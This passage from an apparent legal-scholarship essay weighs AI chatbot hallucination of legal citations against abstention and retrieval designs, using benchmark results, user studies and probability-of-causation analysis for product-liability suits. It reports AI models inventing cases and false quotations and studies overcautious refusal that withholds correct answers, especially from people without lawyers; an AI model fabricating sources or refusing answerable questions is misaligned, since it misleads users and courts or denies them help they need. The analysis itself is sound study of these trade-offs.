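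One of the researchers had selected the statutes by hand, so the models had better material than an ordinary search would give them, but o3 still got more than a fifth of its references wrong. The models received no court decisions, and across all the answers, 67% of references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of references to legislation. Supplying one kind of source may therefore be of little help to someone who needs the other.

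### Legal products against ChatGPT

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal products that lawyers can buy (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on about 200 American legal research questions from large law firms. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran the test in July 2025. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

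The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. These percentages are average marks on a scale from 0 to 3, not the share of answers that were right. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out some of what the model answers contained.

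ChatGPT searches the web by default, so Vals compared retrieval from a closed legal library with retrieval from the open web. It did not compare retrieval with answering from memory. By mid-2025, a general chatbot with search was about as accurate as the specialist tools on these questions, which weakens the argument that only a specialist tool can be a safer design.

The products sometimes abstained or came close to it. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported that they couldn't find the right documents for eight questions, and Alexi did so for two. ChatGPT then often answered from memory, which sometimes earned it marks. One question accidentally tested a false premise by naming the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four products identified the mistake and applied the correct law.

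Vals published no count of invented cases. An answer could score zero for its sources if it cited nothing, cited sources that didn't support it, or cited sources that didn't exist. The test also left out requests for material to support a particular argument, which is what the lawyer with the late airline claim wanted.

The choice of products may have biased the results upward. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals also discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

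### Errors that survive a human user

A fabrication harms a client or a court only if the person using the tool fails to catch it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues measured the fabrications that remained in finished work, using a randomized trial in which law students completed six realistic tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each of 127 students did two tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (which had no legal database), and two without AI, according to Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025).

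The next table shows results from the 2025 preprint, as reported in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The results for work done without AI are as reported in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations found in the finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Gain in quality, in four of the six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
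| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |

Each column covers about 250 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in all of them. vLex, which owned Vincent, advertised that its tool hallucinated "even less than human researchers", but the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to support that claim. The difference between 3 and 11 is more suggestive. If students were equally likely to submit a hallucination with either tool, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

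Students did better work with o1-preview, even though that work contained more hallucinations. The model improved the depth of their legal analysis in three tasks, while most of the gains from Vincent were in clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. An AI company could therefore argue that replacing a reasoning model with a retrieval tool would reduce fabrication but make the work worse in other ways. The claimant would answer that a company can add retrieval to a reasoning model instead. Schwarcz and colleagues expect that combination to do better still, but they didn't test it.

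The published version reports that the tools raised productivity, meaning the quality of work for the time spent, by 50% to 130% in five tasks. Clio, which now sells Vincent, says in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that this version had 137 students, so the counts of hallucinations may also have changed. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the trial, which two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for.

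### Current Westlaw and Lexis tools

Both market leaders, Lexis and Westlaw, have replaced the products in the Stanford test. LLRX dates Lexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel to August 2025, so the Stanford figures of 17% and 33%, from spring 2024, do not cover either product. Law Gazette (2026) reported in June that there were no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential.

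A court decision shows that the newer Westlaw product has not ended the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer named Howe whose staff had used CoCounsel to prepare a brief, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the cases in Howe's briefs were real, but some quotations were false and some arguments were misleading. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe's failure to verify the output.

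This is the kind of error we would expect from a tool that retrieves real cases and then misreports them. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody outside the company knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with the tool without incident. We also learn little about how the false quotations got past Howe's staff, who could have found them by opening the cases.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

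| Test | What it covered | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis and Westlaw products, spring 2024 | A false statement, or a citation that doesn't support the point | 17–33% of answers |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Students using Vincent AI | A hallucination left in the finished work | 3 in about 250 pieces of work |
| Vals AI | Three legal products, July 2025 | Wrong or missing content, marked from 0 to 3 | 19–22% of accuracy marks lost |
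| Dantart | Twelve models with basic retrieval | A nonexistent, misattributed or irrelevant citation | 8.3% of citations |
| Choi and colleagues | Three models given the statutes | A false reference to a statute or court decision | 5–23% of references |
| Das and colleagues | Eight retrieval systems, original questions | A claim that no source supports | 8–48% of answers, 1–18% of claims |

The 33% in the first row is the share of answers with errors, while the 8.3% in the fourth is a share of citations, so the difference doesn't show that legal AI became four times as reliable in two years. The questions also came from different legal systems, and some researchers chose hard ones on purpose, while Vals asked law firms for typical ones.

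The error rate in a single test can depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, of 5,140 citations by fifteen models, 45.2% pointed to a real but wrong legal provision and 1.6% to one that does not exist. Counting both kinds as errors gives a rate of 46.8%, compared with 1.6% for invented provisions alone.

Reported hallucination rates also depend on the database used to check citations. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), researchers kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the collection of court decisions used for checking. The rate changed because a real case looks invented if it is missing from the collection. They conclude that an existence check is good for catching fabrications but should not be reported as a hallucination rate. Their introduction mistakenly describes the 17% to 33% from the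 Stanford test as the share of responses with false citations, though that count also included answers that simply got the law wrong.

To measure a trend, someone would have to ask successive versions of the same product the same questions and grade the answers the same way. Magesh and colleagues published their questions, the products' answers and the grades, so a researcher with access to CoCounsel and Protégé could repeat their test. But the questions have been public for some time, and the companies could have tuned their products to them, so a fair retest would also need new questions of the same kinds.

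## What do the safer designs cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

An AI company may accept the error rates and still argue that the safer design has too many drawbacks. A chatbot that abstains withholds some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Filters and searches use more computing power and make users wait, and a legal search needs a library that someone has to license and keep current. Users might also leave for a product that always answers.

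### Computing, delay and documents

The two-answer filter calls the model three times instead of once. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, which asked four leading models 4,326 questions each under five sets of instructions. That averages about 3 cents a question for both answers, the comparison and the marking, so the filter alone added less. With GPT-5, the filter avoided 30 wrong answers per 100 questions. At the average price, each avoided error cost at most about 11 cents. A legal memo would cost more to check because it is longer.

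Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a cheaper signal that needs only one answer. When a model is about to name the capital of Australia, it gives each possible first word a probability. If it is sure, nearly all the probability goes to "Canberra", and if it is guessing, several cities share it. The score is

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 100

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the 100 likeliest first words. The score is 1 if one word has all the probability, 0.5 if ten words share it equally, and 0 if all 100 do.

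Gabriel and Wang tested this on trivia questions with three small open models. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the first-word score ranked the right one higher 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 79% for agreement with ten further answers and 70% for the model's stated confidence. Gabriel and Wang treat the first two methods as about equal, but the first-word score needs only one answer instead of eleven.

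The first-word score requires access to the model's probabilities, which its maker has but a company renting the model may not. *BEACON* (2026) describes a detector for companies without that access. With five calls to the model, it ranked answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 81% for the full version. But on a set that includes unanswerable questions, the figure was only 56%, so the detector would be a poor safeguard when the lawyer asks for a decision that no court made.

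Generating more answers to the same question does little to catch a model's confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of confident errors persisted through ten further attempts. For confident answers from two small models, agreement between attempts barely separated right from wrong (52% and 54%). A measure based on the probabilities in the model's last layer did better (73% and 69%) and needed no extra answers. Gabriel and Wang likewise warn that their score will miss falsehoods to which the model assigns a high probability.

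Delay depends on the design. The filter can write its two answers at the same time, but it has to finish both before comparing them, so the user can't start reading while the model writes. The first-word score is ready almost at once, and a model trained to abstain needs no extra step. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that checking claims against retrieved documents adds delay and works only when the documents cover the claim. A claimant would need timings from the product itself, because the number of model calls doesn't determine how long a user waits.

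The cost of supplying documents is mostly fixed. A chatbot company would have to license a library from a competitor such as LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, or build one from public court records. Someone then has to add new decisions and mark the overruled ones. For a company with millions of users, this expense is small per user. Checking only whether a case exists is much cheaper because the Free Law Project already maintains a database for that purpose.

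### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L. A filter is worth having when

L × (wrong answers avoided) > (correct answers lost)

so the break-even value of L is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong ones avoided. The table applies this to the results of Kalai and colleagues for the two-answer filter.

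| Model | Correct answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |

The published scores are rounded, so the figure for Claude could be from 0.2 to 0.4. All four models' figures are well below 1, so on these questions the filter benefits even someone who minds an error only two thirds as much as they value a right answer.

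Computing costs change this result only when correct answers are worth little. If a correct answer is worth $1, the GPT-5 filter loses $7 worth of correct answers per 100 questions and costs up to $3.20 in computing, so it is worth using when an error costs more than 34 cents. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, computing becomes the larger expense, and the filter is worth using when an error costs more than 13 cents, or 1.3 times the value of a correct answer.

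A design can be worthwhile overall and still be too strict. In the TruthRL experiment, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 was worthwhile overall if L is 1. But the increase from 0 to +0.5 eliminated more right answers than wrong ones, so a company would have done better to stop at 0.

### Everyday questions

SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because models find them hard. Models make fewer errors on easier questions, so a filter there could block fewer errors and might withhold more correct answers.

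The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro illustrate this. The filter withheld almost exactly the same shares of each model's answers, about 14% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. But Gemini knew more, starting with 71 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 49 and 44 for GPT-5. Its break-even point was therefore more than twice as high. In general,

break-even L = (share of correct answers withheld ÷ share of wrong answers withheld) × (correct answers ÷ wrong answers)

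The next table extends the calculation to easier questions. The middle column assumes the filter still withholds 14% of correct answers, and the right-hand column assumes it withholds only 1%. Both assume it catches 68% of errors.

| Right and wrong answers before filtering, per 100 | Break-even L if the filter withholds 14% of correct answers | Break-even L if it withholds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 49 and 44 (GPT-5 on SimpleQA) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
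| 90 and 10 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| 95 and 5 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| 99 and 1 | 21 | 1.5 |

The third row is the closest to ordinary use, since OpenAI found a major error in 4.8% of a sample of real ChatGPT responses in 2025. At that error rate, whether the same filter is worth using depends on how many good answers it withholds.

The true figure is probably between those in the two columns. Models tend to repeat well-known facts consistently, so an agreement filter should withhold fewer correct answers when the questions are easy. On TriviaQA, for example, such a filter withheld only 6% of a small model's correct answers. A company can measure the share of correct answers withheld on its own traffic, but a claimant usually can't, so California's decision to put the burden of proof on the maker is especially important here.

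Errors are even rarer on some subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when the questions concerned science with a broad consensus. A filter that caught two thirds of these fakes but withheld 14% of the real references would be worthwhile only if a fake did more than about 35 times as much harm as a real reference did good. Looking up each reference in a database is a better safeguard here because it withholds few real ones.

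### Would users leave?

Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would reject a chatbot that often says it does not know. User studies support part of this objection.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 general questions with prewritten answers. Each person saw equal numbers of true and false answers. The system refused no questions for one group, two for others and four for the rest. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Without refusals, the average was 3.38, which works out to about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals scored between 1.2 and 1.9. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

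Even if the system had withheld only false answers, refusing two questions and explaining why, average satisfaction would have fallen to about 3.26. Nahar and colleagues point out that developers use human ratings like these to train models, so the ratings can reward guessing just as accuracy scores do.

But participants' overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they would use it again, were about the same in every group, even when the system refused 22% of questions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so the users most likely to stop using a system that refuses may be among those who most need protection from false answers.

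The experiment also could not show the benefit of abstention, because the refusals replaced true and false answers equally, which left half of the remaining answers false in every group. Participants were therefore right not to rate a refusing system's answers as more accurate. The session took about 17 minutes and nothing depended on the answers, so a lawyer who had used a careful tool for a year might view its refusals differently.

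In real conversations, a refusal sometimes makes the user less likely to continue. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and fulfil an almost identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate how refusals affect whether a user sends another message. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The other six showed no clear effect. Across three versions of GPT-4, the reduction shrank from 17 points for the March 2023 model to 10 for the January 2024 model.

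Kireyev studied only requests that a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals probably concerned safety. The study also measured whether people left the conversation, not whether they stopped using the product. The reason for a refusal seems to matter. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of responses that users had compared, and found that refusals on ethical grounds won far less often than refusals for lack of ability or information. A company's raw figures on departing users may overstate the effect of refusals. For one model in Kireyev's study, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap fell to 3 points when similar requests were compared, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

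A chatbot can do something between answering and refusing, which partly answers Xing. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that partial answers, which gave general information without the details requested, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. They too studied safety refusals, but the approach suits the lawyer's request. The chatbot could explain how the filing deadline works and add that it knows of no decision excusing a late claim. A hedge such as "I think the case is" followed by an invented name would be much less useful, because the user would still have to deal with a fabrication.

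Explaining a refusal can also make users more satisfied with it. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused two questions, but when it refused four, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

A company could also apply strict thresholds only in fields where errors have serious consequences. Nahar and colleagues favor this for legal and clinical tools, and argue that user dissatisfaction alone does not justify a looser policy. Most users would then rarely see a refusal, but those who did would include people who ask about law because they have no lawyer.

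### People without lawyers

Many litigants have no lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. The share is roughly three quarters in state courts, which receive about twenty million civil cases a year. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

An abstention hurts these users more than it hurts a lawyer, who can turn to a library or a colleague. A wrong answer also hurts them more, because they are less able to recognize it. Lou and Shin add that these users are more likely to get wrong answers, because they leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and start from popular misconceptions about the law. Legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already clarified, so published error rates may be too low for this group. An agreement filter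 would probably also withhold more of their answers, because models respond less consistently to unclear questions.

Whether stricter abstention helps them on balance depends on which of the two costs is larger. The next table uses made-up amounts, including $5,000 of damage for an invented case that nobody catches.

| User | Value of a correct answer | Invented cases the user catches | Average harm from an invented case | Harm ÷ value (L) |
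|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who reads every case | $100 | 95% | $250 | 2.5 |
| Lawyer who reads none | $100 | 0% | $5,000 | 50 |
| Tenant without a lawyer | $1,000 | 10% | $4,500 | 4.5 |

For a model that is right 95% of the time, the filter that withholds 14% of correct answers has a break-even point of 4.0. It is well worth using for the careless lawyer, barely worth using for the tenant, and not worth using for the careful lawyer. If the tenant had no other source of help and a correct answer were worth $2,000 to them, the filter would no longer be worth using for them either. All three would benefit if it withheld only 1% of correct answers. Making the filter more accurate would therefore help people without lawyers more than making it stricter.

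When a request leaves out a fact, a chatbot can ask for it instead of guessing or declining to help. If a tenant asks how long they have to respond to an eviction notice, for example, the chatbot can ask which state they live in. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models silently filled in facts missing from a request 41.1% of the time.

Besides affecting the user, an invented case wastes the time of the judge and the other side, who got no benefit from the chatbot. The user's willingness to accept errors in exchange for quick answers doesn't reflect the time these other people lose.

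### What makes a cost acceptable in court

The classic formula for negligence compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and risk-benefit tests for product design make much the same comparison. The burden of abstention is the value of the lost answers plus the extra computing, and the burden of retrieval includes the library. The benefit is the number of errors avoided times the average harm per error. No rule makes a loss of 5% of correct answers acceptable and 10% unacceptable.

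Under *Barker*, a jury may consider the adverse consequences of a safer design. Falling user satisfaction is some evidence of these, but it is weak if people prefer answers they suspect are wrong. Losing customers hurts the seller, but probably counts only to the extent that it shows the product has become less useful. The company could also argue that a user who switches to a competitor's model that guesses is no safer than before, though this argument is weaker if the competitor faces the same liability.

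No single figure can settle whether a safer design is worthwhile, because people with very different stakes use the same model. Kalai and colleagues point out that even OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying the size of either gap. A jury judging one threshold for the whole product would have to weight each use by its frequency, which only the company knows.

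A claimant can avoid much of this difficulty by proposing a narrower change, such as having the chatbot look up each court citation before displaying it, instead of abstaining more on every subject. The company's evidence about frustrated users and lost trivia answers would then be largely irrelevant, because the change wouldn't affect those answers. The main drawbacks would be that the company has to run the lookups and maintain the database, and that the lookup can't confirm real decisions missing from it. This approach works better for invented cases than for bad medical advice, because a program can recognize a citation by its format but has no similar way to identify a dangerous sentence about medicine.

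## Does a lower error rate show that a specific harm would have been prevented?

A claimant who has shown that a safer design was available and worth its cost must also prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defect. In an ordinary civil case, this must be more than 50% likely. The court has to decide what would have happened with one question, but error rates are measured across hundreds or thousands.

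### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm that occurred would not have occurred under the alternative design. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use a headache to explain why statistics seldom determine this probability. In their made-up trial, 30% of people who take aspirin recover, compared with 12% of those who don't. Ann can use these figures to decide whether to take an aspirin. If she has already taken one and recovered, it is harder to say whether the aspirin cured her, because some people recover without it and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had gone without. The trial shows only that the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%.

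The same calculation works for chatbots. In the Stanford test of legal research tools, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions and Lexis+ AI on 17%. At those rates, if 1,000 people each asked one such question, 430 would get a hallucinated answer from GPT-4 and 170 would get one from Lexis+ AI. If those 170 are all among the 430, the other 260, or 60% of the 430, would have avoided a hallucinated answer by using Lexis+ AI. If the two groups overlap less, more of the 430 would have avoided one, possibly all of them.

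Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result. If the error rate is p0 under the actual design and p1 under the alternative, the probability of necessity is

- at least (p0 − p1)/p0, or zero if the alternative has the higher error rate
- at most (1 − p1)/p0, or 1 if that is smaller

They also prove that nobody can narrow this range without more data or assumptions. The table gives the range for two comparisons from the Stanford test and for Mistral, a small model that answered multi-step questions with and without retrieved documents.

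| Actual design → alternative | p0 | p1 | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → Lexis+ AI | 43% | 17% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-4 → Westlaw | 43% | 33% | 23% | 100% |
| Mistral alone → Mistral with documents | 63.6% | 59.4% | 7% | 64% |

The probability is above 50% in the Lexis comparison, but could be above or below 50% in the Westlaw comparison. The upper limit falls below 100% only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, as they do for Mistral.

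These limits are calculated as if both error rates were exact, but the Stanford test had only 202 questions. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the lower limit for Lexis could be from about 45% to 72%. Because that range extends below 50%, the estimate of 60% is weaker evidence for exceeding 50% than it appears.

The calculation also assumes that the claimant resembles the people or questions in the test. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, so the lower limit is 12.5%. But when patients choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who don't. At the experiment's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for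 all of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. It therefore caused both deaths among its users, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

The numbers are illustrative, but people do choose which chatbot to use, so the users of different products may differ. Someone who relies on a general chatbot for legal research may have no law library and may ask vaguer questions than a researcher would. A test that randomly assigns questions to products would not capture these differences.

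### Doubling of risk

The lower limit exceeds 50% whenever the actual design's error rate is more than twice the alternative's. Courts have often used this doubling of risk as a test for legal responsibility in cases about drugs and chemicals. GPT-4's error rate was about 2.5 times Lexis's and 1.3 times Westlaw's.

A ratio below two does not prove that the alternative would have failed. Dawid and colleagues warn against this inference, which an AI company might draw from the Westlaw figures. But the claimant has the burden of proof, and so still loses if the only evidence is inconclusive statistics.

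Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, discuss the French diabetes drug benfluorex. A study of more than a million patients found that those who took it went to hospital with heart valve disease 3.1 times as often as those who didn't. For a patient like those in the study, the probability that the drug caused the disease would be at least 68%. But the paper stresses that even perfect evidence about a drug's general effects bears only indirectly on one patient's illness.

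*Causality and Association* (2007) raises a more basic objection. Suppose three quarters of a town's taxis are blue and the rest are yellow, and an unidentified taxi hits someone. With no other evidence, the chance that it was blue is 75%. A court that accepted this as proof would make the blue company pay for every such accident, including the quarter that yellow taxis caused. The article notes that a relative-risk approach is specifically approved for cancers linked to radiation, but suggests it may be hard to reconcile with legal thinking elsewhere.

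A doubling-of-risk test would have the same all-or-nothing effect on AI companies. A company whose safer design would have removed 60% of errors would pay for every error, while one whose design would have removed 40% might pay for none. This objection is strongest when nobody can get better evidence about the particular accident, but with software, an expert can often run the same question again.

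### Filters, retraining and retrieval

The lower limit becomes the exact probability if the alternative never causes an error that the actual design would have avoided, a condition statisticians call monotonicity. Dawid and colleagues consider it a strong, perhaps too strong, assumption about a drug, and say that nobody can check it because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) also calls it "often strong in practice".

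A filter that only withholds answers meets the condition automatically, because it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer filter of this kind, so the share of errors it removed is exactly the average probability that it would have prevented a given error. That share was about 68% for GPT-5 (30 of every 44 errors), Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but only 33% for Claude Opus 4.5.

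The 33% for Claude is worse for a claimant than the "at least 23%" for Westlaw. The Westlaw figure is a minimum, so the true figure could be above 50%, in which case retrieval would probably have helped. Rounding in the published scores could put the Claude figure anywhere from about 28% to 39%, but that is still below 50%, so on average the filter would probably not have helped.

Retraining and retrieval can both introduce new errors because they change the answers. In the Stanford results, for example, GPT-4 hallucinated on one of twenty requests to state an established legal rule and Westlaw on nine, so Westlaw made at least eight errors that GPT-4 did not. On the false-premise questions, GPT-4 hallucinated twice and Westlaw five times, so Westlaw made at least three more such errors.

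Westlaw's new errors raise the lower limit on the probability of necessity. Westlaw hallucinated on 66 questions, including at least 11 on which GPT-4 had not, so the two tools shared at most 55. GPT-4 hallucinated on 87, so Westlaw avoided at least 32 of those, or 37%. Without the information about new errors, the lower limit was just under a quarter. But the new errors also weaken the claimant's argument that the design was defective, because they make the alternative less attractive.

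An expert could go further and directly count how many of GPT-4's 87 hallucinations each legal tool avoided in that run, because Magesh and colleagues gave every tool the same questions and published the graded answers. No such comparison is possible for Ann, who can't both take the aspirin and go without it. The count would describe only those 202 questions.

### From the average to one question

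A claimant can get more relevant evidence by looking only at questions similar to the one that caused the harm. Dawid and colleagues show that information about a person's characteristics can greatly change the range for the probability of causation. In one of their examples, a treatment doubles the recovery rate overall, and the probability that it caused a patient's recovery is at least 50%. That lower limit is 80% for one half of the patients and zero for the other half.

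The same thing happens when we divide the Stanford questions by type. Each percentage below is the lower limit for someone GPT-4 misled on a question of that type. The upper limit is 100% for every type.

| Type of question | GPT-4 hallucinated | Lexis+ AI would have avoided at least | Westlaw would have avoided at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 34 of 80 | 53% | 21% |
| Varies by place or time | 34 of 70 | 62% | 15% |
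| False premise | 2 of 22 | 0% | 0% |
| Simple facts | 17 of 30 | 94% | 71% |

The test provides strong statistical evidence that either product would benefit someone misled about who wrote an opinion. It provides no such evidence for the lawyer who asked for a case that no court decided, because both products hallucinated more often than GPT-4 on false-premise questions. There were only 22 of these questions, so the test can't rule out a benefit either. A 60% average over all the questions would have hidden this difference.

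A consistency filter misses any falsehood that the model repeats every time, and even questions of one type can differ in how consistently the model repeats a falsehood. GPT-5's average of 68% could come from a filter that catches about two thirds of errors almost every time and the remaining third almost never. The probability that the filter would have caught the error that harmed a particular claimant might then be close to 100% or close to zero.

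### Replaying the prompt

An expert would get better evidence by running the logged prompt, with the earlier messages and the company's hidden instructions, many times on both the original model and the safer version.

Suppose two lawyers have each received an invented case, and an expert runs each lawyer's prompt 1,000 times with the original design and 1,000 times with an alternative that adds retrieval.

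| | First lawyer | Second lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an invented case, original design | 600 | 950 |
| Runs with an invented case, alternative design | 90 | 900 |
| Probability of necessity, from the general limits | 85% to 100% | 5% to 11% |
| Probability of necessity, if the runs are independent | 91% | 10% |

The first lawyer has a good case on causation, and the second has almost none. Averaging the two prompts gives error rates of 77.5% and 49.5%, which put the probability that the harm would have been prevented between 36% and 65%, but these averages don't fit either lawyer's case.

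The last row deals with a chatbot's random word choices, which have no natural counterparts under a different design. If the expert treats the two designs' choices as unrelated, the original model's failure doesn't affect the alternative's chance of failing. The probability of necessity is then the share of the alternative's runs without an invented case, which is 910 in 1,000 for the first lawyer and 100 in 1,000 for the second.

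The expert can do even better for a two-answer filter, because the harmful first answer is already in the log. The expert keeps that answer, generates 1,000 second answers and counts how often the filter would have found a disagreement. If it would have found one 880 times, the chance that it would have withheld the harmful answer is 88%. If the model named the same invented case in 930 of the second answers, the chance is 7%.

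Checking whether a citation exists is even easier. The expert looks up the logged citation in the database as it stood on the day the chatbot gave it. If the citation isn't there, a chatbot that displays only verified citations would not have shown it.

The computing should be affordable. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost about 3 cents a question on average, so 1,000 replays of a short question might cost around $30. Access to the original model is a bigger problem, because companies retire old models and only the company can run a model whose parameters it has never released. A later version may know more or abstain more often, so its behavior is poor evidence of what the original would have done. For a tool with retrieval, the expert also needs the document collection as it was at the time, since a search today might return a decision published last month or a news story about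 the lawsuit.

Replays are harder to interpret when the conversation is long. Suppose the chatbot first invented a case in its third reply and the lawyer relied on its tenth reply. A replay that starts with the ninth message keeps the invented case in the conversation, so the model is likely to repeat it. A replay that starts with the third reply avoids this, but the lawyer would then have written different messages. Rerunning the model can't show whether a lawyer told that no such case exists would have stopped looking, rephrased the request until the chatbot produced one, or opened a competing product.

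Hindsight can also distort the result. An expert who knows which answer caused the harm can always find a threshold strict enough to withhold it, because a system that refuses everything withholds every error. The expert should therefore set the threshold using other questions, before scoring the harmful answer. It should also be the same threshold the claimant defended as worth its drawbacks. Otherwise, a claimant could propose a lenient filter when the issue is lost answers and a strict one when the issue is causation.

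Dawid and colleagues make a similar point about Ann. If she hadn't taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, so the question has no precise answer until someone specifies the alternative. Choosing it is partly a matter of legal policy, as the 2013 paper on statistical evidence explains. When governments sued tobacco companies over health costs, a possible defence was that smoking saved money because smokers died earlier. Courts have usually refused to hear that argument, and have compared the real world with one where people live just as long but in better health. For an AI product, the more natural comparison is similarly with a safer version of the same product, though the company might argue that the lawyer would otherwise have used a rival that guesses just as often.

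### Rules that ease the claimant's burden

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that because AI models are opaque, claimants will often be unable to link an injury to the developer's carelessness. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the claimant has to show that the test would have led the developer to change the model or hold it back. Weil concludes that developers should be liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts already have ways to deal with this problem by relaxing the proof of causation.

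One is the heeding presumption, for cases where a company failed to warn of a danger. It is hard to prove that someone would have followed a warning they never saw, so courts let claimants reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. A similar presumption would help a claimant who must prove they would have accepted "I know of no such case" and stopped looking.

Another rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The drug might have caused the disease even at a normal dose. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Abstention and retrieval are meant to make invented cases less likely, so a claimant who proved carelessness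 would nearly always satisfy this rule. This is a weakness here because a jury could find causation for the second lawyer in the example, even though that lawyer's prompt produced an invented case in 90% of the safer design's runs. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version may be especially favorable to claimants.

Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because the motel was more at fault and the family would have had difficulty proving causation. This goes further than *Barker*, which still requires the claimant to make an initial showing of causation.

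Shifting the burden makes good sense when the company has retired the model, deleted the logs or refused access, because it then controls the best evidence. It makes less sense when the claimant could have replayed the prompt but chose not to. The Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm similarly observes that many courts are lenient toward claimants when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could.

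Another argument for a shift is that companies would have a reason to preserve records if missing ones counted against them. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their products' risks, since test results can become evidence against them. They have the same reason not to keep logs and old models.

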